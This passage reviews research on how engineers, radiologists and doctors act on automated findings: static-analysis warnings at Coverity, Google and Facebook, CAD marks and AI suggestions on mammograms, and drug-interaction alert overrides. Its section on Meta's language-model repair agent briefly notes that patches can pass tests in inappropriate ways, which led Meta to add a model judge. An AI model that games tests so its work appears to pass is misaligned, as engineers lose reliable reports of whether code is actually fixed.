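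Coverity responded by dropping some checks. For years it didn't report concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. The tool could find them without much difficulty, but many users couldn't follow the explanation. Bessey and colleagues reasoned that a user who wants to confirm a warning has to repeat the tool's analysis in their head, so users are likely to misjudge a warning that rests on a complicated analysis. Users never see the analysis that removes false warnings, so they let that part of the tool become far more sophisticated.

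These are a vendor's recollections and include no counts. A vendor also has an interest in blaming its users when they reject its warnings. Google later had the same problem with its own engineers and kept better records.

### Google's "effective false positives"

Between 2006 and 2011, Google tried three times to get its engineers to use FindBugs, a Java analyser. Sadowski and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, describe all three attempts as failures. First, Google ran the tool every night and listed its warnings on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. Next, a small team sorted new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers also spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640. At least 1,106 warnings therefore seemed worth a bug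 report but weren't fixed. According to Sadowski and colleagues, many of the bugs were real, but a significant fraction weren't important enough to fix.

In the third attempt, FindBugs posted its warnings as comments during code review, when a second engineer reads a proposed change before it enters the codebase. Google stopped this in 2011, partly because unwanted warnings had made users lose confidence in the tool.

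Google's tool builders came to judge warnings by what engineers did with them. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) defines an "effective false positive" as any warning that the user chooses not to act on. This includes a true warning that an engineer misunderstands and ignores, but not a mistaken one that leads the engineer to make the code more readable. Of the warnings that engineers reviewed in the 2009 week, 84% were effective false positives.

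The definition is useful for deciding whether a tool's warnings are worth interrupting people for, but it treats each finding as a whole and so can't be used to tell which part failed. An engineer may ignore a warning because nothing is wrong at that location, because the explanation is confusing, or because the fault is real but too minor to repair. Raising the tool's threshold is a sensible way to reduce warnings about sound code, but if the problem is confusing explanations, it discards real faults that engineers might have fixed had the message been clearer.

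Tricorder, the platform that succeeded FindBugs at Google, runs many analysers on each proposed change and posts their warnings in code review. Google requires that fewer than 10% of each analyser's warnings in code review be effective false positives. The 2018 article's first author admits to having chosen this limit "somewhat arbitrarily". The limit is close to zero for checks that stop a program from compiling, since a false warning would block an engineer's work. Under a 10% limit, the reviewer in the thousand-file example would catch only about 4 of the 20 faulty files, even if engineers acted on every true flag.

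Each Tricorder warning has a "Not useful" button for anyone who dislikes it and a "Please fix" button with which the reviewer can ask the author for a repair. If the warning comes with a suggested fix, the author can preview it and then click "Apply fix". Google scores each analyser by

not-useful rate = Not useful / (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix),

where each term is a number of clicks. In the 2015 account, an analyser at 10% or more went on probation, and Google might switch off one above 25%. The rate for the whole platform was typically about 5% in late 2014.

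The formula behind that 5% leaves out warnings that people ignore without clicking anything, so it doesn't give the share of effective false positives. On an average day Tricorder produced 93,000 findings, and reviewers clicked "Please fix" on 716 and "Not useful" on 48. The gap between findings and clicks overstates how many warnings people ignored, because most findings were on lines that the change didn't touch, and Tricorder hid those by default. Many engineers also fixed problems before a reviewer could click. Google couldn't measure how many warnings engineers had seen, so nobody knows how many they ignored. The click rate is better evidence of how often warnings annoy people, which is mainly how Sadowski and colleagues interpret it.

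The button also helped by letting people report what was wrong. For one analyser, 75% of these reports came from people who had misread the warning, and its team dealt with them by rewording the message or linking to more documentation. Another check, from 2014, covered a text-formatting function that recognises only the placeholder "%s". About once a week, an engineer reported that the warning was wrong because the number of placeholders matched the number of values. Each time, the engineer had used some other placeholder, so the warning was right. The team changed the message to state that only "%s" works, and the reports stopped.

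This is only one check, but it is clearer evidence than Coverity's anecdotes because the team changed only the explanation, not the detection, and people stopped reporting true warnings as mistakes.

A suggested fix can also serve as an explanation. For one family of Java checks, clicks on "Please fix" and clicks to preview the fix rose and fell together, while clicks on "Apply fix" were much rarer. Sadowski and colleagues suspect that code authors opened the preview to see what the reviewer was asking for, then made the change in their own editor. By January 2018, authors were applying about 3,000 suggested fixes a day, and "Not useful" got 250 clicks a day. However, Google's analysers mostly make simple checks, and the fix is often mechanical.

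### The same analysis at a better moment

Infer, Facebook's analyser for mobile apps and other code, at first failed much as Google's dashboard had. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that the team ran it every night on the Android app's whole codebase, looked through the results by hand, and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Almost nobody acted on them, although the team thought fewer than 20% of the warnings were false. The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the problems it reported, even though the analysis and its rate of false warnings had not changed.

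Facebook's developers gave two explanations. Someone who gets a warning about old code has to put aside their current work and recall how that code works, whereas the author of a change under review already has the code in mind. It's also hard to find the right person to fix a problem in old code, whose author may have left the company. Having many other tasks probably made engineers even less likely to act on these warnings. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) says that warnings about code already in the main codebase usually arrive as tasks, and that an engineer can easily have hundreds waiting.

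The comparison is imperfect because the warnings were different. The nightly run covered all existing code, including code that had worked for years without visible trouble. In code review, Infer normally reports only problems that the change introduces. In a survey, Google's engineers called 74% of problems "real" when the compiler caught them in new code, but only 21% when they received a patch for the same kind of problem in existing code. Testing and review had probably already caught the worst bugs in the existing code. Repairing old code can also break something, so Coverity's customers often left known bugs in it. Part of Infer's success therefore probably came from a higher base rate of bugs worth fixing, but that is unlikely to explain the whole rise from almost nothing to over 70%.

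Google's third attempt with FindBugs showed that good timing isn't enough on its own. Infer succeeded in review while reporting complicated findings, which Coverity advised avoiding. One of its warnings about OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rested on a trace of 61 steps through the code, and OpenSSL's developers fixed that bug and 14 others that Facebook reported. For some types of bug, more than half of the fixes that Facebook examined in 2017 were for problems that spanned several procedures, which simpler analysers would have missed. Facebook's engineers asked for help with concurrency errors, which Coverity had given up reporting. They were about to make part of the Android app run several tasks at once and expected such errors. People seem more willing to work through a hard explanation when they already expect the problem.

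Facebook also sets different thresholds for different problems. It accepts more false warnings from Zoncolan, its analyser for security and privacy flaws, because a missed flaw can do great harm. Security specialists review many of Zoncolan's findings first and pass on the important ones, so a false warning often takes up a specialist's time without interrupting the engineer who wrote the code. More than 80% of Zoncolan's reports led to action, and the tool found 43.3% of Facebook's severe security bugs.

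### When the warning comes with a fix

Facebook built two tools, SapFix and Getafix, that propose repairs for problems other tools have located. SapFix works with Sapienz, an automated testing system for mobile apps that reports the exact lines at fault. Facebook reported that developers fixed about three quarters of the problems Sapienz found. They judged only 48% of SapFix's patches correct and edited half of those before using them, so about a quarter of the patches were usable without changes. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ, but Sapienz's locations were clearly more useful than SapFix's patches.

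Getafix mostly proposes repairs for Infer's warnings. For each type of warning, it derives general patterns from past changes in which people fixed that type of problem. It then ranks the patterns that fit the new code and shows the developer only the top-ranked one. In *Getafix*, Bader, Scott and colleagues (2019) tested the tool on 1,268 past bugs of six types. Its first suggestion was identical to the human fix for 12% to 91% of the bugs, depending on the type.

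The type with 91% was an inefficient way of storing a number, which has a few standard repairs. One of the two types with 12% was the possible "null dereference", where a program may crash because it tries to use an object that doesn't exist. To repair this, a developer has to know whether the object can be missing and what the program should do if it is, such as skip one step, leave the function or stop with an error. The right choice often depends on knowledge that isn't in the code near the warning, so the remedy can be hard to find even when the location is certain. The percentages understate Getafix's ability, however, because even a difference in spacing counted as a mismatch.

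In live use, developers accepted many more of the suggestions. Over three months, they dealt with about 250 null-dereference warnings that came with a Getafix suggestion:

| What the developer did | Share of warnings |
|---|---|
| Accepted the suggested fix | 42% |
| Wrote a fix with the same effect | 9% |
| Wrote a fix that Getafix knew but hadn't ranked first | 10% |
| Wrote a different fix | 19% |
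| Removed the code in question | 10% |
| Added an assertion | 10% |

An assertion tells the analyser that the object is never missing, so in those cases the developer probably thought the warning was false. In another 39% of cases, the developer changed or removed the flagged code in a way Getafix had not proposed. A system that discarded the warning whenever the proposed fix was wrong would have lost those repairs.

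The table covers only warnings that developers dealt with, so it can't show how many they ignored. It also doesn't show whether the accepted fixes were right. Before Getafix showed a fix, it checked only that Infer no longer gave the warning, and 84% of its first choices passed. A line that leaves the function when the object is missing will remove the warning even if skipping the rest of the function is unsafe. A patch that merely passes the tests has the same weakness.

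Bader and colleagues also measured whether showing a suggested fix made developers more likely to deal with two related types of warning. It raised the fix rate by 4% for one type and 12% for the other, or about 80 extra repairs a month in total. Developers also fixed the second type about twice as fast. These gains are useful but much smaller than what Facebook got from moving Infer's warnings to code review.

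### Predicting which warnings people will act on

If developers ignore many warnings, a company could train a model on their past behaviour and show only the warnings they are likely to act on. Several research groups tried this with warnings from tools such as FindBugs and reported almost perfect predictions. In 2022, Hong Jin Kang and colleagues showed that mistakes in the experiments had inflated the results. One of the model's inputs was the share of nearby warnings that developers had acted on, and the researchers had counted the warnings the model was supposed to predict, so the input contained information about the answers. Many of the warnings in the test data also appeared in the training data.

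The labels were unreliable too. The researchers had counted a warning as acted on if it was gone from a later version of the program, but Kang and colleagues found that these labels often disagreed with human judgement. One reason may be that developers sometimes make a warning disappear by removing the code or adding an assertion, as they did in a fifth of the cases in Getafix's records. Even with perfect labels, a model would learn to predict what developers do, so if they tend to ignore a confusing but true warning, the model would learn to hide it.

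### Patches from a language model at Meta

More recent tools use language models to write the repair. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Meta, formerly Facebook. When a test fails, an older, rule-based program collects the error message and tries to identify the change that caused the failure. An agent based on Meta's Llama models then searches the code, edits it and runs the tests, and it can revise its patch when a test or a static analyser reports a problem. On 123 past failures, the agent solved 28.5% without this feedback and 42.3% with it.

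Because a patch can pass a test in an inappropriate way, Meta's engineers added a second language model to judge whether patches meet the company's standards. They calibrated it on patches that engineers had labelled by hand. In testing, 87% of its rejections were correct. Patches that the model accepts go to whoever wrote the change that broke the test or whoever wrote the test, along with a record of the agent's steps. This gives them some of the relevance that Infer's nightly warnings lacked.

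Over three months, engineers reviewed 80% of the agent's patches and merged 31.5% of those they reviewed, or about a quarter of all the patches. More than two thirds of the reviewed patches went unmerged even though they had passed the tests, the static analysis and the judge, so these checks still left much for people to decide. Some of the unmerged patches may have been correct, for example if someone had already fixed the problem another way. The merge rate is also weak evidence about the best current models, which are much stronger than the ones Meta used.

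Engineers told Maddila and colleagues that a partly correct patch from the agent could be a good starting point for their own fix, and that some patches started discussions about underlying problems in the code that had confused the agent. Other engineers complained that the solutions were only partly correct. The merge rate counts all these patches as failures, including any that led an engineer to the right repair.

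## Computer marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD), which radiologists began using in the late 1990s, marks areas of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that may contain a cancer. The radiologist then decides whether to dismiss the marks or recall the woman for more tests. A mark gives the radiologist little more than a place to look, whereas a static analyser's warning also names the rule that the code breaks. CAD is the longest practical test so far of findings that consist mainly of a location, and US clinics used it on tens of millions of mammograms.

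Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searches the images from a screening examination, usually two views of each breast, for clusters of tiny calcium deposits and dense patches that may be tumours, and marks each suspicious spot. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes how readers in a UK trial used one such system, R2 ImageChecker. The readers had instructions to study the films on a light box in the normal way first. They then looked at a paper printout of the marks. The system was meant only to stop them overlooking something, and they still had to judge whether a marked spot was malignant.

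### Two thousand marks for one extra cancer

Cancer is rare among women who come for screening. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, counted 3,159 cancers in 625,625 US examinations, or about one in 200. ImageChecker marked around 90% of cancers and put an average of 2.06 marks on each case. Among 1,000 women, five of them with cancer, that comes to about 2,060 marks. Even if the software marks each cancer it detects in both views, only about nine of those marks are on a cancer, so more than 99.5% are false. (In FROC terms, the system finds 0.9 of the cancers at a cost of about two wrong marks per case.)

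Most of the correct marks are also redundant, because radiologists find more than four in five of these cancers without help. At the most optimistic, according to Lehman and colleagues, CAD raises the number of cancers found by 20%, which would mean one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) gives about 2,000 false marks for every real cancer marked. At two marks per woman, that figure fits better as the number of false marks for every cancer that the radiologist would otherwise have missed.

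Coverity's customers stopped trusting a tool when 30% of its warnings were false. Radiologists could tolerate a much higher share of false marks because looking at a mark again takes seconds, whereas checking a warning about code can mean tracing a long path through a program. A missed cancer is also much worse than most missed bugs.

### Good tests, poor results in practice

The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998. Lehman and colleagues describe the early supporting studies as laboratory work that measured how often the software marked known cancers on selected mammograms. Such studies don't measure what a radiologist does with the marks. In some later studies, radiologists recorded a decision without CAD, then looked at the marks and recorded a second one. In this design, every cancer added at the second step counts as a gain from CAD. If radiologists search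 less carefully at first because they know the marks are coming, they would have found some of those cancers without CAD.

Radiologists can also find more cancers by lowering their threshold for recalling women. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that had been passed as normal at an earlier screening. Of these women, 31 had developed cancer before their next screening. With CAD, the radiologists' recall rate rose from 32.2% to 42.1% for women with cancer and from 16.9% to 23.9% for healthy women. These rates give a d′ of about 0.5 both with and without CAD, so the radiologists had become more willing to recall women but no better at telling which ones had cancer.

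In 2001, radiologists used CAD on less than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms.

In *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography*, Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) studied computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary practice, using data on 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that period. Specificity (the share of healthy women who are not recalled) fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at those seven, according to NEJM Clinician. NIH adds that recalls rose by 32% and biopsies by 20%. Sensitivity also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount, and overall accuracy was significantly lower with CAD, according to Health Imaging's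 *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*. Fenton and colleagues estimated that each additional cancer diagnosis due to CAD came with 156 needless recalls and 14 needless biopsies.

Seven facilities are not many, and their radiologists were still learning to use the software. A year later, another large study, led by Gromet, reached the opposite conclusion. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that CAD helped single readers find more cancers with only a small increase in recalls. But Gromet compared different periods, so other changes over time may have contributed to the result.

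Lehman and colleagues used a larger data set from a later period, 2003 to 2009, when radiologists had more practice with CAD. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |

None of these differences is significant, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the result. CAD did increase the detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts, from 0.9 to 1.2 per 1,000. Some of these cancers never become dangerous, so finding more of them is a doubtful benefit.

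The most worrying result comes from the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it. Their sensitivity was 89.6% without CAD and 83.3% with it, a significant difference. Because the same radiologists read both sets, the difference can't be explained by weaker radiologists using CAD more. But the 45,990 examinations without CAD would include only about 230 cancers at the usual rate, and the two sets of mammograms often came from different clinics. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the comparison. Still, a tool that only adds marks to an image shouldn't lower sensitivity if radiologists search as carefully as before.

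### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Alberdi and colleagues had already found a possible explanation. In the UK trial, 50 readers saw 180 cases with and without CAD, and the marks made no significant difference to their average sensitivity or specificity. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, so the researchers assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had marked ten of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11, and marked nothing on the other nine.

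Twenty readers from the trial read the new set with CAD and recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial. To check whether harder cases explained the drop, the researchers gave the same set to 19 other readers without CAD, who recalled 68%.

| Cases | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
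| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks (12) | 8% | 13% |
| Healthy, no marks (18) | 6% | 12% |

The largest fall is for the cancers without marks. Even when the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably undetectable on a mammogram, readers with CAD recalled only 33% of the remaining unmarked ones, against 54% for readers without it.

The two groups were different people, and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random. A correct mark should not make a reader miss a cancer, yet the first row of the table shows that readers with CAD recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, by nine percentage points. If that gap reflects a general difference between the groups, only about 16 of the 25 points lost on unmarked cancers could be due to CAD, and about four of the 13 points lost on wrongly marked ones. This correction is rough because it rests on ten correctly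 marked cancers, but it makes the evidence about missing marks considerably stronger than the evidence about misplaced ones.

Readers with CAD recalled fewer women, healthy or not, in every row of the table. Their discrimination (d′) was 1.3, compared with 1.5 without CAD, and their criterion for recall was 0.6, compared with 0.3. Most of the lost sensitivity therefore came from a greater reluctance to recall.

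Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could have this effect. Readers may search an unmarked image less thoroughly and never see the cancer. Or they may see something suspicious, notice that the software hasn't marked it, and decide that it is probably harmless. In the second case, readers treat the missing mark as a diagnosis, which the software was not designed to give.

Relying on missing marks is reasonable. Suppose the software misses 10% of cancers and leaves about a quarter of healthy women unmarked, roughly as in the UK trial. If one in 200 women has cancer, the risk is about one in 170 for a woman with at least one mark and one in 500 or less for a woman with none. The absence of marks is thus more informative than their presence, and experienced readers may have learned this. In the new test set, though, a third of the unmarked cases had cancer, and nobody had told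 the readers that the software would do so badly. Of the ten readers who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the marks more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting.

How reassuring a missing mark should be also depends on the false-alarm rate. If two systems miss the same share of cancers, a negative result from the one with the higher false-alarm rate is weaker evidence of health, because fewer healthy women get a negative result from it. Radiologists seem to overlook this. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, they estimated the probability of cancer from a system's result and its error rates, but took the false-alarm rate into account only when the result was positive.

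### Searching for rare targets

Laboratory experiments can vary the marks while controlling the images. People miss a high proportion of rare targets even without marks to distract them. *The message matters*, an article on how the wording of CAD results affects such searches, cites experiments by Drew and colleagues and by Kunar and colleagues in which a correct mark reduced misses. But when the system failed to mark the cancer, or the cancer lay outside the marked area, people missed more cancers than they did without CAD.

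A likely reason is that people have to decide when to stop looking. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, note that searchers don't clearly remember where they have looked and can rarely check everything. As the title indicates, cues relevant to the task lead people to stop sooner. A mark that usually points to something worth seeing can therefore lead people to pay less attention to the rest of the image.

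In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), participants who searched the image before the computer marks appeared missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks together with the image, and raised no more false alarms. Kunar also let participants call up the marks when they wanted them, but few did.

The readers in Alberdi's experiment also had instructions to study the films first, but they still missed more unmarked cancers. They had the printout beside them from the start, whereas Kunar's participants couldn't see the marks until they had searched. Perhaps only an enforced order works. Warnings also have a mixed record. In Kunar and Watson (2023), *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling participants about the drawbacks of CAD beforehand made no difference, but a stronger warning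 with more forceful instructions reduced their over-reliance.

### A wrong category instead of a wrong mark

The false marks in Alberdi's experiment don't seem to have led readers to recall healthy women, but a wrong diagnosis from an AI system can be much more persuasive. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories on the standard BI-RADS scale, which runs from "negative" to "highly suggestive of malignancy" and helps determine what happens to the patient next. The researchers chose a category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. These suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

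| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had been reading mammograms for almost 11 years on average, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Experience helped, but even this group was wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy a median of nine out of ten and their own skill a median of two.

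The percentages can't be compared directly with those for CAD marks. The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so some of the errors may be due to difficult images, and choosing the exact category is harder than deciding whether to recall someone. Dratsch's participants also began with ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas anyone who had used CAD in screening had dismissed thousands of false marks. But a radiologist can accept a suggested category as a complete answer, while they still have to decide what a marked spot is.

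Seeing which area the AI relied on may even help radiologists reject a wrong diagnosis. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus a heatmap of the areas that influenced its result. When the researchers deliberately made the AI wrong, automation bias occurred 36.1% of the time without the heatmap and about 17% with it. One explanation is that radiologists have a reason to overrule the AI when they can see that it relied on a harmless area. But the experiment was small, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* notes that it took place at a single centre and that half of the cases had cancer. The interface in Dratsch's experiment also offered a heatmap, as the figures in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show, but most of the wrong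 suggestions still led to wrong answers.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence about newer systems comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

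*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between a normal screening and the next one. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates from an earlier analysis.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
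|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading. The university also describes the difference in interval cancers (82 against 93) as a 12% reduction. The trial shows that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure, but the data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

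The gain in sensitivity is significant and, unlike the gain in the early experiment with 19 radiologists, did not come from recalling more healthy women. Specificity was equal, and d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0. Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women found at screening. There were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have shown up within the follow-up period. Finding them earlier may help the women, particularly as many were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm.

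One reason MASAI went better than the older studies is that its software was much better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. The 44% cut in reading implies that roughly one examination in eight got a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* studied a separate group of women, and there the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If the same held in Sweden, about one in 20 women with the top score had cancer, compared with about one in 170 women with a mark from the old CAD.

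MASAI also organised the work differently. In the United States, CAD added marks to every image, and the radiologist had to sort through them. MASAI used the score to direct the second reader's time to the examinations most likely to contain a cancer, and to show the first reader how suspicious each examination was.

The group with AI differed from the other in its scores, its marks and its number of readers, so it is impossible to say how much the marks contributed. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, shows that AI can help without marks to guide the search. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists in that study read without seeing the AI's results, and that any examination above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had picked it out. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. It also prevents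 the AI's failure to flag a cancer from affecting the radiologists' own search.

### Newer marks and where radiologists look

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tracked radiologists' eyes as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without an AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. The radiologists were more accurate with AI. According to figures published by cancer.fr, the share of the breast that they looked at directly fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, while the time they spent looking at the cancers rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Total reading time hardly changed. The marks therefore shifted attention away from unmarked areas, and in this set of cases the shift was beneficial. *Sharper Screening* reports that the radiologists tended to search more widely before they switched the marks on, an approach that Kunar's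 results would support.

The shift is harmful when the AI misses the cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from the English screening service with a median of 14 years' experience. They first worked without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system that marked each region scoring at least 10 out of 100. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to results published in July 2026 and reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

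Their eyes also moved slightly less, from 0.47 fixations per second to 0.44. A change this small seems unlikely to explain why they missed nearly half of the cancers they had found before. The misses fit better with Alberdi's second explanation, in which readers see the cancer but take the missing mark as a sign that it is harmless.

False marks again did little damage. On the 14 healthy cases with false marks, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. One of these mammograms had three marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it for recall without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured readers about the places the AI had marked. If so, a mark with a score works partly as a diagnosis, and the experiment can't show how the marks would have affected readers without scores.

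Taib and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should set their thresholds to miss as few cancers as possible, since readers can dismiss false marks. They add that manufacturers should do this without increasing the number of marks, because readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. With a given detector, however, a threshold that misses fewer cancers also produces more marks.

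AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* reports that, a week after these results, another study in the same journal found that AI helped general radiologists detect more cancers, bringing them closer to breast specialists. The two results are compatible. In Taib's test set, the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35%). If an AI system missed only 10% of cancers, a 32-point fall in radiologists' sensitivity to those cancers would lower overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, and a 3.6-point rise on the other 90% would make up for it. A clinic could therefore find more cancers with AI while its radiologists became worse at catching the ones the AI misses.

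The balance can also change without anyone noticing, for example if an update to the mammography machine or the AI causes the system to miss more cancers. In an editorial on Taib's study, quoted in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases typical of its own patients.

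## Drug-safety alerts in hospital prescribing

Unlike marks on a mammogram, drug-safety alerts usually propose an action as well as pointing to a problem. Some prescribing systems block the order until the doctor takes that action. Hospitals have used such alerts for decades, so there is plenty of evidence about what doctors do when an alert identifies a real danger but proposes the wrong response.

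When a doctor enters an order, the software compares it with a database of rules and with the patient's record, which lists other drugs, allergies and test results. For example, if a patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the software shows an alert because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The alert names the two drugs and the risk, and it may suggest cancelling the order, changing a dose, choosing another drug or monitoring the patient. Davis (2005), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, describes a system in which the doctor could then proceed, revise the order, stop it or request more laboratory tests.

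The location here is the pair of drugs, the diagnosis is the risk of bleeding, and the remedy is the suggested action. The software can look up the interaction in a table, but the right remedy depends on facts that may not be in the record. The patient may have taken both drugs before without trouble or may need the antibiotic for only a few days, or there may be no good alternative. In any of these cases, a doctor can reasonably keep both drugs and test the patient's blood more often.

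### What an override rate measures

In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues count an alert as overridden if the doctor neither cancelled nor changed the order. A doctor who acts on an interaction warning by ordering extra blood tests, but keeps both drugs, has therefore overridden the alert. The 2006 review covered 17 papers and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, except for serious overdose warnings, of which they overrode about a quarter. The more recent *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a similar rate, with doctors at one hospital overriding 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

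Some researchers have also judged whether the overrides were appropriate. Karen Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 outpatient alerts, and the results appear in the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* and HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. EHRIntelligence reported on alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that recommended a different dose because of a patient's kidney function. The table adds a three-year study of inpatients at a 793-bed teaching hospital.

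| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, all types | 53% | 53% |
| Outpatients, kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Inpatients, several types | 73% | about 60% |
| Brigham inpatients, dose changes for kidney function | 100% | 90.5% |

Doctors overrode most of the kidney alerts in both the outpatient clinics and the Brigham, but reviewers thought the overrides were usually wrong in the clinics and usually right at the Brigham. Only 12.5% of the Brigham's dose-change alerts were appropriate. The two groups of reviewers may have used different standards, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A high override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether doctors are careless or the alerts are bad.

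A doctor's override rate doesn't show whether they overrode the right alerts. Suppose ten out of 100 alerts call for a change to the order. A doctor who changes exactly those ten orders has an override rate of 90%. A doctor who changes ten orders at random has the same rate, but on average changes only one of the ten that needed it.

Doctors can also be right to override a valid alert. In a Boston primary care study that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode about nine in ten alerts, but the study's reviewers found fewer than four in ten to be false. When doctors had overridden a valid alert, the reviewers agreed with them 95.6% of the time. In those cases the interaction or allergy was real, but the order didn't need to change. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) compares its own alerts favourably with drug-safety systems by assuming that the share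 of alerts doctors override is close to the share that are false. In the Boston study, that assumption would have more than doubled the estimated number of false alerts.

An alert that a doctor followed wasn't necessarily useful, either. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 200 overridden alerts and 182 that doctors had followed, all for drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant, so at least 154 of the 182 followed alerts were not.

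Most overrides of drug-safety alerts do no harm. In a study of intensive care, about four in five overrides were appropriate, but the inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential injury from a drug. A hospital therefore has to review a sample of patients' records to know whether its alerts work.

### A trial that enforced the remedy

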